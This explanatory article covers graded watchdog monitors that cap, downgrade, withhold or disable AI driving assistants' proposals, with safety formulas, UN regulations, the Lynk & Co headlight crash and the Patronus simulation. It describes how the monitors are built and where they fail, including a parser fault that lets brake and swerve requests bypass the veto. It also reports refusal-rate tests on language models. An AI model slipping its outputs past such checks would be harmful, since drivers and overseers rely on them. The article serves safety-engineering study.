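# Graded watchdog vetoes over AI driving advice: how a monitor limits, downgrades or blocks an assistant's output, and what the driver may overrule

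## The assistant, the watchdog and the driver

A graded watchdog veto is a safety arrangement for cars that carry an AI assistant. The assistant, often a large language model or a vision-language model (which takes in camera images as well as text), proposes actions to the driver or the driving system, such as a speed, a lane change or a setting. The watchdog is a separate monitor that checks the assistant's outputs while the car is driving. Its veto is "graded" because it can do more than allow or block a proposal. It can also cap the proposal, reduce its authority, or temporarily switch off one function of the assistant. The driver keeps some power to overrule both the assistant and the watchdog.

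No standard or single paper defines the whole arrangement. The account below combines research on runtime monitoring and human factors, recent driving systems built on language models, and the rules for driver assistance.

### What assistants do today

Until recently most of these assistants only talked. Tesla put the chatbot Grok into its cars in July 2025, and according to Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* it could not at first control any function of the vehicle. A year later Grok handled navigation, made phone calls, played music, adjusted the climate control and opened the glovebox. Tesla was catching up with most premium makers, which already had language models in their cars. In China even cheaper cars had them as standard. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the companies that have introduced such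 assistants or are working on them. Some voice commands can already affect safety, such as turning the wipers on and off, which Tesla includes in its *Voice Commands* list.

Other assistants can change how the car drives. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto released what it calls a VLA Driver Model in August 2025, according to 42how's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). VLA stands for vision-language-action, meaning that one model takes in images and speech and produces driving actions. The driver can tell the car to drive slower or change to the right lane, and the car can remember that its owner likes to do 80 km/h on a particular road, according to 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches*. When Li Auto announced the technology in March 2025, the trade news site Gasgoo listed "Take the left lane" among the commands.

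Tesla has been working on similar voice control for Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance package. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla's head of AI replied "Working on it" to an owner who wanted to direct the car by voice, and that Elon Musk's estimate pointed to an autumn release. The feature may not have arrived yet, since the new version 15 functions described in late November in Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* do not include spoken driving commands.

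### Advice, requests and who watches the road

Advice goes to the driver and has no effect until the driver acts on it, for example by turning the wheel or pressing a button after the assistant says the left lane is moving faster. A request goes to software, such as the lane-change planner or the lamp controller, and takes effect as soon as that software accepts it. Both are advisory outputs, provided that the driver or another component must accept them first. A command that goes straight to the hardware is not advisory, even if it is marketed that way.

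A watchdog can intercept a request to the car's controls at the interface between the assistant and those controls. It has to check spoken advice before it reaches the loudspeaker, because it cannot withdraw a sentence the driver has already heard.

How much the driver can contribute depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, published by the engineering society SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the driver has to watch the road all the time, even when the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. At Level 3, the system watches the road within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for), and the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, but the system still works only within a limited domain. Level 5 removes that limit. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving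 (Supervised)* describes a package that changes lanes by itself but leaves the driver responsible, which makes it Level 2.

The level of automation matters because a watchdog can turn an assistant's request into a message for the driver. A Level 2 driver should be watching the road and can judge the message against it, but a Level 3 driver may be reading email and unable to do so.

### The Lynk & Co crash

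On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, hit a highway guardrail in China. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that the driver had asked the car's voice assistant to turn off the interior reading lights, but the system turned off the headlights instead. According to City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026), the software took the request to mean "turn off all lighting". The road was unlit, and the driver could not turn the headlights back on by voice. An opinion piece, CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots*, gives the assistant's reply as "This function is temporarily unavailable" and adds that the car had no physical headlight stalk, which City News Service does not mention.

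The evidence is better than usual for an incident of this kind. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) notes that there is both dashcam video and an acknowledgement from the maker. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* reports that Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20. It is less certain that the darkness alone caused the crash, and InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* qualifies that claim with "allegedly".

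Lynk & Co sent out a software update within about a day. Drivers can now switch off the headlights of a moving car only by hand, Mu Jun said in a statement quoted in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

Owners of other cars then tried the same thing. Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor outlet, reported that Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 carried out "turn off all lights" on the move, while Tesla's system told the driver to park first and Xiaomi's required the car to be in Park. Ismail relays that in such tests most cars blocked a specific command to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague one about all the lights. One would expect this pattern from a safeguard that checks the wording of the request. Checking the outgoing command would have been easier, because that command would switch off the headlights of a moving car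 in the dark, however the driver phrased the request.

Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the crash was better seen as a stage in the development of smart cars than as a failure of product quality, and that voice recognition might need five to ten years or longer to mature. If he is right about the timing, cars will need a safeguard that still works when recognition fails. CleanTechnica instead applies the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job, and argues that a chatbot never needed access to the headlights. That is hard to dispute for headlights, but the principle helps less with an assistant that proposes lane changes, because it cannot do its job without access to the driver or the driving system.

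Chinese regulators are planning an intermediate approach. City News Service reports that new standards, expected to take effect in 2027, will cover voice control of high-risk functions such as headlights, braking and steering. In a moving car, a voice command to turn off one of these functions would either not take effect automatically or need a second confirmation and a physical action, such as pressing a button.

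### Why the assistant's own refusals are not enough

Language models already refuse some requests, so a maker might hope to leave the checking to the assistant. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of this idea by recording how often six language models refused unsafe prompts. They based the prompts on their DriveSafe taxonomy, which sorts the risks of driving assistants into four domains (technical, business, societal and ethical), then into categories, failure modes and finally 129 specific risks. They wrote one driving scenario and one unsafe prompt for each specific risk.

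On technical risks, which cover faulty reasoning and retrieval, the refusal rate ranged from 19% for DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral-Small to 58% for Gemma2-9B-IT. On societal risks, Claude-3-Haiku refused 86% of the prompts and GPT-4o-Mini refused none. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a single prompt per risk gives little evidence of how they would respond to other phrasings. Every societal figure is also a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that it is based on very few prompts. Refusal is also not always the best response. One of the queries that Kumar and colleagues give as potentially harmful is whether the driver may overtake on the right if the left lane is blocked, and a correct statement of the local law would serve that driver better than a refusal.

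Even a perfectly cautious model would have had no reason to refuse the request in the Z20 case, because turning off the reading lights is harmless. The component that turned the request into the wrong command was also the one that would have had to notice the error.

The taxonomy includes problems that a watchdog can miss. A monitor with access to radar and the car's speed can catch a dangerous lane change, but it has no way to catch a wrong account of traffic law or a biased remark about other road users.

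### A component that proposes, one that checks, and a fallback

Engineers addressed this kind of problem in the 1990s with the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It pairs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify with a simpler one that performs worse but that engineers can verify. A decision module monitors the machine and checks whether it is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller could bring it back to safety. The complex controller stays in charge until shortly before the machine would leave that region, when the module switches to the simple one. If the engineers have defined the region correctly, the complex controller can make errors nobody foresaw without endangering the machine.

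Safety engineers call a closely related design doer/checker. The doer produces a command, and the checker tests it against a set of limits. If the command fails, the system disconnects the doer and switches to a fallback. Finding a good moment to change lanes in dense traffic is difficult, while recognising that a car is about to occupy the same space takes little more than distances and speeds. The checker can therefore be the smaller component, and engineers can concentrate testing and proof on it. But the two must not share the same errors, because a checker that relies on the assistant's perception of the road will miss any hazard the assistant failed to detect.

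A safe fallback for driving advice is often easy to find. If the assistant's lane change does not happen, the car stays in its lane, which is usually safe for the next few seconds. For headlights at night the safe default is "on", so a system that can switch them off but then does not switch them on again falls back to the unsafe state.

In computing, "watchdog" originally meant a timer that a program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs and misses a reset, the timer restarts the machine. The timer cannot detect a program that runs smoothly but produces nonsense.

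Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Secure and Safe Applified Automated Vehicles*, used "watchdog" for a monitor that looks at what driving software is about to do. They imagined a car that, like a phone, runs apps from outside developers, which provide its self-driving functions. Before an app reached the market, one program would analyse its source code and a simulator would run it against recorded traffic. These checks would still miss some problems, because the recordings might not include a rare situation and two installed apps might conflict. Some faults also appear only under particular physical conditions. In one of their examples, an app that steers along a stored path worked well in gentle curves but lost control in a sharper one, and the driver had to take over.

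Jia and colleagues' watchdog therefore runs in the car, as a process with privileges over the apps. It intercepts the apps' control messages, senses the surroundings and runs a basic collision-avoidance algorithm. When it detects that an app is about to cause a collision, it declines or overrides the command, stops the car or keeps it in its lane, and treats further commands as invalid. They wanted its code to be small and verifiably safe. When they wrote, they had not yet built the planned prototype on a Lincoln MKZ.

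### Why two answers are too few

The 2017 watchdog does nothing until a collision is imminent, then blocks the app entirely. That works as a last line of defence against a rogue app but is much less suited to advice. An invented but ordinary case, used throughout, shows why.

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway where traffic keeps to the right. The assistant proposes a change into the left lane. Another car in that lane is 60 m behind, travelling at 35 m/s (126 km/h). The driver is watching the road, as Level 2 requires, and the car has a function that could carry out the lane change.

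The rear car is closing at 5 m/s, so it would close the 60 m gap in 12 seconds if neither car changed speed. Many drivers would pull out here and speed up a little without concern. But if the sensors have underestimated the rear car's speed and it is actually doing 40 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the gap would close in six seconds. The lane change would take up part of that time.

A watchdog that can only pass or block a proposal to overtake a slow lorry risks an error either way. Blocking it may be a false veto, which restricts a safe output, and passing it may be a missed veto, which lets an unsafe output through. A false veto keeps the driver behind the lorry for no good reason, and after enough of them the driver finds the assistant of little use. Changing the threshold for blocking makes one error rarer and the other more common. It does not help with proposals that are sound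 in general but wrong in one detail, or with those that have only thin evidence behind them.

Graded responses give the watchdog options for such cases. The six-step scale in the table combines responses that appear separately in the fields named at the start; no source sets out all six.

| Response | What the watchdog does | In the lane-change example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Lets the output through unchanged | The proposal reaches the driver, and the car changes lanes once the driver accepts |
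| Limit | Lets the output through with a cap, such as a lower speed or a smaller steering offset | The car may signal and move towards the lane marking but not cross it |
| Downgrade | Takes authority away from the output | The driving system gets no request; the display shows the driver a faster car approaching on the left |
| Withhold | Blocks this one output and puts a safe default in its place | The driver hears no proposal, and the car keeps its lane |
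| Partial disabling | Switches off one function of the assistant for a time | Lane-change proposals stop for a while; navigation and music carry on |
| Full disabling | Switches off the whole assistant | The driver continues without it |

The first four responses each apply to a single output, while disabling is based on the assistant's record. If a watchdog has withheld five lane changes in ten minutes, that is evidence about the assistant's reliability, and judging the sixth from scratch would ignore it.

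Several of the measures described above fit on this scale. The Lynk & Co update resembles partial disabling, except that it is permanent and applies only while the car is moving. The button press in the planned Chinese rules is a downgrade, because it turns a command into a question for the driver. The 2017 watchdog either passes a command or withholds it and shuts out the apps, with no level in between.

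The steps are ordered by how much they restrict the assistant, which does not always match how safe they are. If a limit leaves a car halfway towards the left lane, the driver behind may be more confused than if the car had changed lanes or stayed put.

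## What the watchdog checks before advice goes through

The right response to a proposal depends on what is wrong with it. A badly worded lane-change suggestion needs different treatment from one that would put the car in front of faster traffic. The checks below run roughly from easy to difficult. The first needs little more than the assistant's output and a list of allowed actions, while the last is meant to detect situations the assistant can't handle reliably.

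### Format and permitted actions

A language model produces text, but the later checks need a definite action, such as "move one lane to the left now". The watchdog therefore first compares the output with the actions the car accepts, and blocks it if nothing matches.

*Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a simulated driving system that pairs a conventional planner with Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. Twenty times a second, the planner lists up to six options: keep the lane, shift slightly to either side, change lane to either side, or stop. It blocks any option that would pass too close to an obstacle, and the model chooses among the rest. A parser then searches the model's answer for exact keywords and turns them into a command. If it finds none, the car defaults to keeping its lane if the way is clear.

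This parser can reject sound advice because the model may write "Nudge to the right" where the parser requires a fixed tag. Pal also found that the software cut off prompts after 1,200 characters. The menu came at the end of the prompt, so the model sometimes had to choose from options it had never received. A count of rejected outputs would wrongly attribute both faults to the model instead of the software around it.

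A more tolerant parser that interprets meaning is planned for Pal. It would accept some good advice that the current parser rejects, but it could misinterpret advice, and a misinterpretation switched off the Z20's headlights. A parser can also let requests bypass later checks. Pal's parser turned requests to brake or swerve into ordinary menu options before they reached the veto, so the veto applied only to requests to accelerate.

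The car should sometimes refuse a well-formed command. "Headlights off" is valid in a parked car but not while driving in the dark, so the list of permitted actions has to depend on the car's speed and the light outside. For lane changes, it also depends on the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for Level 2 systems, forbids a system from proposing a manoeuvre across a lane marking that vehicles may not cross.

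In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) checked planned paths against Chinese traffic law, which they wrote as logical formulas. Under their version of one red-light rule, a car that is within 2 m of the stop line and not turning right must slow to below 0.5 m/s within three seconds. The law itself is vaguer, and engineers can change these figures.

The check gives a margin as well as a pass or fail. For the speed condition, the margin is 0.5 m/s minus the car's speed, so a car at 0.3 m/s passes by 0.2 and a car at 2 m/s fails by 1.5. When a rule joins several conditions with "and", its margin is the smallest of theirs. A shrinking margin lets the software correct the path before the car breaks the rule. The method needs a planned path, so it can check a requested lane change but not a spoken remark about who has right of way.

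### Physical safety

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed:

TTC = d / (v_rear − v_front)

In the running example, the TTC is 12 seconds, the time the rear car would need to close the gap. That looks ample, given that Pal's planner brakes fully only when the TTC to something ahead falls below 1.5 seconds.

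TTC is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for what happens if someone brakes. Two cars travelling 5 m apart at 30 m/s have an infinite TTC, because at constant speed they never meet. A TTC check can also miss relevant road users. Pal's version leaves out those more than half a metre behind the car, because it assumes that a car overtaking in the next lane is not on a collision course. This makes sense while the car stays in its lane, but in the running example the only vehicle that matters is behind the car, so the check would ignore it.

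Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, does allow for braking. It sets a minimum distance between a car and the one in front, which Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, give as:

d_min = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b₂. The rear car responds after a time ρ, during which it may be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

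This example assumes a response time of 0.5 s, during which the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s². The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 17.75 m before it brakes and another 162 m while braking, and the front car stops in 56.25 m. The required distance is 123.5 m, about twice the actual gap, so the lane change fails the RSS check even though it passes the TTC check.

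UN rules contain a third test, written specifically for lane changes. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, a situation is critical if the lane change would force an approaching car to brake too hard. The limit is 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins. With that much braking, the approaching car must be able to stay at least as far back as the front car travels in one second. The minimum distance is:

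S = (v_rear − v_front) · t_B + (v_rear − v_front)² / (2a) + v_front · t_G

The delay t_B is 0.4 s, the braking deceleration a is 3 m/s² and the remaining time gap t_G is 1 s. In the running example, the three terms are 2 m, 4.2 m and 30 m, so the minimum gap is 36.2 m and the 60 m gap passes.

Regulation 171 keeps this rule but states it in words. It allows the 0.4-second delay only if the system has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second, while the car was already moving sideways, before the car crosses the lane marking. Without that evidence, the delay is 1.4 seconds, which raises the minimum gap in the example to 41.2 m. These provisions come from the original 2024 text. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition, incorporates a first series of amendments that took effect on 26 September 2025.

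The UN and RSS distances differ so much because they cover different events. The UN formula assumes that the front car keeps its speed and the car behind only has to slow down moderately. RSS assumes that the front car makes an emergency stop and the car behind brakes half as hard. The RSS distance depends heavily on this difference in braking. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², the distance would fall to 42.5 m and the lane change would pass.

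A watchdog that used only the UN formula could approve a lane change that ends in a crash if the car then has to brake hard. But the rear car takes about 3.5 seconds to travel 123.5 m, and a watchdog that required that much space would reject many lane changes that drivers make every day. Even the UN distance has drawn objections. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, records a proposal to let manufacturers use their own formula, on the grounds that the official one doesn't account for how vehicles move and requires gaps that seldom occur in some traffic.

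Regulation 171 adds a softer condition for lane changes that the system proposes and the driver confirms. The system should aim not to make an approaching car slow down at all, unless traffic makes it necessary. In the example, the driver behind will have to slow down unless the car in front speeds up, so the proposal would be better if it included a higher speed.

An apparently empty lane also needs a rule, because a fast car may be just beyond the sensors' range. When the sensors detect no car, Regulation 171 requires the system to assume one at the edge of their rearward range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. For lane changes that the driver confirms, the assumed speed is the speed limit plus 10%, still capped at 130 km/h. Regulation 79 uses a similar assumption to set a minimum speed for changing lanes. If the sensors reach only 55 m behind the car, the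 shortest range the regulation allows, the system may not normally change lanes below about 85 km/h. At lower speeds, a car approaching from behind at 130 km/h would have too little room to slow down.

All these formulas depend on their inputs. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that RSS treats the limits on braking and acceleration as fixed, although a fault or a protective system can reduce a car's ability to brake. Their monitor changes the RSS figures when it predicts reduced braking ability. RSS also doesn't account for perception software that misses or misidentifies an object.

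### The age of the advice

A proposal that was correct for the scene the assistant saw can be wrong by the time it arrives. In Pal's set-up, which ran on a single consumer graphics card, the model took between 8.4 and 24 seconds to answer, with a median of about 11. The simulation ran at roughly half speed, so a typical answer was based on a scene about five simulated seconds old. The car kept using each answer until the next one arrived, and nothing checked the answer's age.

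One remedy is a fixed expiry time. In the design by Hoffmann and colleagues, each calculation has a maximum age for its inputs, and a central monitor checks that they are within it. This catches a sensor that has stopped reporting. But a fixed limit doesn't adjust to traffic, and advice that is two seconds old may be fine on an empty road but useless at a busy junction.

Pal proposes a validity horizon that does depend on the traffic, though it is not yet part of the system. For each road user, the software works out the earliest time at which that road user could reach the car. Suppose the road user is at distance d, is closing at speed v and accelerates at the worst plausible rate a. It then covers the distance when vt + ½at² = d, which gives:

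t = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

The advice remains valid for the shortest of these times minus the model's latency τ, the time it took to produce the answer:

T_valid = min(t) − τ

In the running example, d is 60 m and v is 5 m/s. If the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s², it could close the gap in 5.6 seconds. Advice that took two seconds to produce leaves 3.6 seconds. Advice that took six seconds arrives too late, so the watchdog discards it. With no acceleration, t would be the TTC of 12 seconds.

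The formula allows too much time for a lane change, because it measures the time until contact and the manoeuvre becomes unsafe well before that. As the rear car accelerates, the gap shrinks and the distance that the UN rule requires grows. In the example, the gap falls to the required distance after about 1.9 seconds, when both are roughly 47 m, so the advice that took two seconds is already too old.

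The driver's response and the manoeuvre also take time. Regulation 171 normally requires the car to signal for at least three seconds before it starts to cross the lane marking. If a proposal has 3.6 seconds left and the driver takes one second to confirm it, it expires before the three seconds of signalling are over. The watchdog therefore has to repeat the physical check just before the car moves over. Regulation 171 similarly requires that, even after the driver has confirmed a manoeuvre, the system start it only if the target lane is free and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists.

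A validity horizon also misses changes that don't involve anyone approaching. A traffic light can turn red, or the slow lorry that prompted the lane change can leave the motorway. The formula also covers only the road users that the sensors had detected when the assistant began work.

### The operational design domain

A proposal that passes every earlier check may still fall outside the function's operational design domain, so the domain check compares present conditions with the manufacturer's limits, such as road type, speed range and visibility of the lane markings. Regulation 171 calls these limits system boundaries. When the system detects that it has crossed one, it must end its assistance in a controllable way, switch the affected function to stand-by and tell the driver.

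Regulation 79, for example, allows an automatic lane change, which the driver starts with the indicator, only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists, have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and have at least two lanes in the car's direction of travel. The car must confirm these conditions by at least two independent means, which could be a map and a camera. The map may be out of date and the camera may misread the road, but the same error is unlikely to affect both.

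The check is weakest where the car cannot detect the limit. A manufacturer may know that a function performs badly on ice but have no sensor that reliably detects ice. Regulation 171 allows such gaps if the manufacturer documents them and convinces the approval authority that they do not make the system unsafe. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to amend the rules on detecting boundaries.

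A domain check can also be written into the code but never used. Pal's software includes stricter limits for school zones, bad weather and darkness, but no part of the program activates them, so the car drives the same way by day and by night.

Engineers can test the conditions in which a camera finds the lane markings, but it is much harder to list the conditions in which an AI assistant's language model gives good advice. The watchdog therefore needs another way to detect when that advice is likely to be poor.

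### Confidence and unfamiliar input

The simplest sign would be the model's own estimate of its confidence. When Pal's car gets stuck, the software prompts the model for a plan to free it, and the answer must include a statement of confidence. The planner's emergency braking stays active during the manoeuvre, whatever the model outputs.

The model's stated confidence is weak evidence because it comes from the same model and images as the plan. If the model misses a car, that does not lower its confidence. The figure would be useful only if engineers had compared it with results and found, for example, that plans rated 90% certain succeeded about 90% of the time. They would also need to repeat the comparison for night, rain and other difficult conditions. Running the model several times and comparing the answers would give a better indication, but it takes time that a moving car may not have.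 Pal takes a single sample to limit the delay.

A watchdog can also examine a network's internal activity instead of its words. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on a small satellite, which a neural network steered to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The engineers first ran simulations and fitted a statistical model linking the network's internal activity to its success or failure. In orbit, this model served as the watchdog, using the same kind of activity to estimate how likely the network was to meet both requirements. It also produced an outlier score, which indicates how far the situation differs from the simulations.

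The watchdog's estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low throughout, as it should have, because the simulations had included similar situations.

This is encouraging, but it is only one episode. The satellite missed its target because it was turning away from the Sun, as the engineers had intended, so the watchdog predicted a conflict between two known goals rather than a malfunction. The episode also did not show whether the outlier score rises when the situation is unfamiliar. Networks of this type are much smaller than driving assistants. They typically have two to six hidden layers with at most 512 nodes each, while the model in Pal's car has 10 billion parameters. A carmaker that buys its assistant as an online service may also have no access to the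 model's internal activity.

Pal's unfamiliarity score was supposed to pick out things that do not belong in traffic, such as a mattress on a motorway. The software instead calculates the share of road users whose behaviour has changed since the last cycle, for example from steady driving to approaching the car's path, so a mattress that lies still adds nothing to the score. Pal's planned replacement would use the model's own understanding of the scene, which would make the check depend on the component it is supposed to check.

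Even a good outlier score would have limited use. A high value is a reason to demand more evidence before accepting a proposal, but a low value doesn't show that the proposal is right, because a model can also be wrong in situations that resemble earlier ones.

### Who supplies the evidence

To check advice to move into the left lane, a watchdog needs data on whether that lane is free. It should not rely on the assistant's perception software for this, but perception software of its own may become too complex to verify.

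In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) wanted a monitor that engineers can verify, that steps in only when necessary and that catches real dangers in a wide range of conditions. They argued that a conventional monitor cannot do all three, because telling real dangers from false ones takes sophisticated perception. Their example was a monitor that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, in falling snow. If the monitor brakes when a small share of the beams hit something nearby, it brakes for snowflakes, but if it requires a large share, it misses a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow would help, but engineers would then have to verify the filtering algorithm.

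In one proposed design, the main driving system supplies the evidence and the monitor only checks it. For each action, the driving system submits a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an explanation of what the readings show. To show that the road ahead is clear in falling snow, the system selects laser beams that passed the snowflakes and reached something further away. Nothing blocked the paths of these beams, so if enough of them cover the road ahead, no obstacle above a certain size can be there.

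The driving system may use any algorithm to find these beams. The watchdog only has to confirm that they are genuine and close enough together, which is a far simpler task. The sensors digitally sign their readings, so the driving system can select readings but cannot invent them. The watchdog also has to check the time of each reading, because a signature does not show that the reading is recent. Without this check, a genuine reading of an empty lane from five seconds ago would count as proof that the lane is still empty.

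The assistants in today's cars produce a sentence or a command without supporting sensor readings. In the lane-change example, the car's perception software would have to assemble the certificate. Proving that a space is empty would not be enough, because the decision depends on the speed of a car that is known to be there.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the monitor its own perception but kept it minimal. They looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the system had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier, and in the fourth it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. They argued that to avoid a collision, a car needs to detect that something is in the way but doesn't need to identify it.

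Their design therefore runs a simple geometric algorithm beside the learned object detector. The algorithm groups lidar points into obstacles without identifying them, and takes only about 40 milliseconds on a single processor core. If it finds an obstacle that the learned detector missed and a collision is possible, the safety layer takes over.

The advantage of the simple algorithm is that engineers can work out in advance what it will detect. In a simplified version of their analysis, it finds every obstacle whose height y satisfies y ≥ ax + b, where x is the distance and a and b depend on the lidar. They can then calculate how far away the car will detect an obstacle 10 cm high and, given its brakes, how fast it can safely drive. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, under conditions the engineers specify. Checking a lane change also requires the speed of the car behind.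 A car without lidar cannot use this algorithm.

Sun and colleagues widened the range of rules a monitor can check but assumed accurate sensor data. Hoffmann and colleagues dealt with the loss of braking or steering and left perception errors mainly to backup sensors and data shared between vehicles. Of the later systems described above, Pal's comes closest to the older idea of demanding evidence. When the model recommends accelerating in an emergency, the planner has to find another road user within 30 m behind, closing at more than 5 m/s. But the planner takes positions directly from the simulator, where they are always exact.

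### When the assistant and the watchdog share a sensor

Running the same check twice does not help if both copies contain the same fault. Bansal and colleagues make this point about backup computers and recommend combining different kinds of methods, such as satellite positioning and motion sensors. The same applies to how the watchdog senses the road.

Suppose the assistant overlooks an approaching car once in 1,000 lane changes, and the watchdog misses one car in 100. If their errors are independent, both fail on the same lane change once in 100,000. But if half of the assistant's errors come from dirt on a rear sensor that the watchdog also uses, the watchdog misses those cars too. Both then fail together about once in 2,000 lane changes, or roughly 50 times as often.

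Adding more checks does not solve this problem. In the running example, suppose the shared sensor reports the rear car's speed as 35 m/s when it is really 40 m/s. The table gives the results for both speeds, with the actual gap still at 60 m. The UN figures use the longer delay of 1.4 seconds.

| Check | At the reported 35 m/s | At the true 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 12 s | 6 s |
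| RSS distance | 123.5 m | 174.1 m |
| UN lane-change distance | 41.2 m | 60.7 m |
| Earliest time to close the gap | 5.6 s | 4.2 s |

All four results in the middle column are too optimistic because they rest on the same wrong measurement. With the correct measurement, the UN test changes from a clear pass to a narrow failure. The agreement between the four checks is therefore weaker support for the proposal than it appears.

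A car can catch some of these faults by testing its sensors. Regulation 79 requires the lane-change system to detect when dirt, ice or snow has blinded a sensor. After each engine start, the system may not change lanes until it has detected a moving object beyond the manufacturer's declared minimum rearward range. This shows that the sensor had enough range at that moment, but not that the speeds it reports are right.

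To catch perception errors, the watchdog needs a second measurement from a different kind of sensor, such as radar beside a camera. Someone has to decide in advance what the watchdog does when the two disagree, as they sometimes will. If the radar reports 40 m/s and the camera 35 m/s, a cautious rule uses the higher speed, even though this will block some safe lane changes. Pal's simulations cannot show how well such a rule works. In them, the model receives camera images and the planner has perfect data, so perception errors never cause the two to disagree.

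## Graded responses to a single piece of advice

After the checks, the watchdog has to combine their results, which may conflict, into one response. In the running example, the lane change passes the UN test for approaching cars but fails the RSS test. A graded monitor can choose a response between accepting and blocking the advice, so it doesn't have to follow one test and disregard the other, as a monitor with only those two options would.

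A monitor that can only accept or replace an assistant's output is not graded, even if it runs several checks. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts several steps ahead whether the car will stay safe, keep out of restricted areas and still be able to complete its mission. It then either accepts the command or switches to a fallback that keeps the lane and slows down. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the Simplex pattern and compares the path planned by a vision-language-action model with the current navigation command. If the two conflict, a rule-based planner takes over.

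Five other recent systems have more than two, but what they grade differs from one to the next.

### Evidence that depends on the request

Patronus, Pal's simulated driving system, restricts its language model in three places. The first is the menu of checked manoeuvres, which still lists blocked options and shows what the obstacle is and how far away it is, so that the model has the reason for the rejection. If the model picks a blocked option anyway, the car goes down the list, starting with keeping its lane, and takes the first safe option. It stops only if no other option is left.

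The planner also caps the speed, which counts as a limit on the six-step scale. The cap is 85% of the planned speed for a small shift to the side and 70% for a lane change. The car drives at the cap or at the planner's current target, whichever is lower, so the model can slow the car down but cannot make it go faster than that target.

The third restriction is a veto on requests outside the menu. How much corroboration the planner demands depends on the request:

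| Request from the model | Evidence required | Result without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | None | The car brakes anyway, and the software logs the braking as unnecessary if nothing is within 6 m ahead and no pedestrian is in the way |
| Emergency acceleration | Another road user within 30 m behind, closing at more than 5 m/s | The car keeps its lane at normal speed |
| Swerve | Less than 3 m of clearance on the present path, or a pedestrian within 8 m on the path ahead | The car keeps its lane |

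The idea is that needless braking wastes a little time and is slightly uncomfortable, while needless acceleration or swerving can cause a crash. The thresholds are Pal's first estimates, and the categories are coarse. The software labels cyclists as vehicles, so a pedestrian 5 m ahead would justify a swerve but a cyclist at the same distance would not.

In the current build, this veto cannot change what the car does. Braking needs no approval, and the parser fault described earlier keeps swerve requests from reaching the veto. Acceleration requests do reach it, but the speed cap applied afterwards cancels any increase.

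Pal plans a version that checks every action the car is about to take and requires stronger evidence for riskier ones. Slowing and stopping are low risk and pass without further checks. A shift within the lane is medium risk and only has to be a safe option on the menu. Accelerating, changing lanes, crossing lane markings and the multi-step manoeuvres that free a stuck car are high risk, and the planner's own physics has to support them. An approved emergency acceleration could then exceed the planner's target speed.

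This is a better design because renaming a request no longer exempts it from the veto. But Pal does not yet specify what would corroborate a lane change. The present rule for swerving covers only the space ahead, so it would not account for a fast car approaching from behind.

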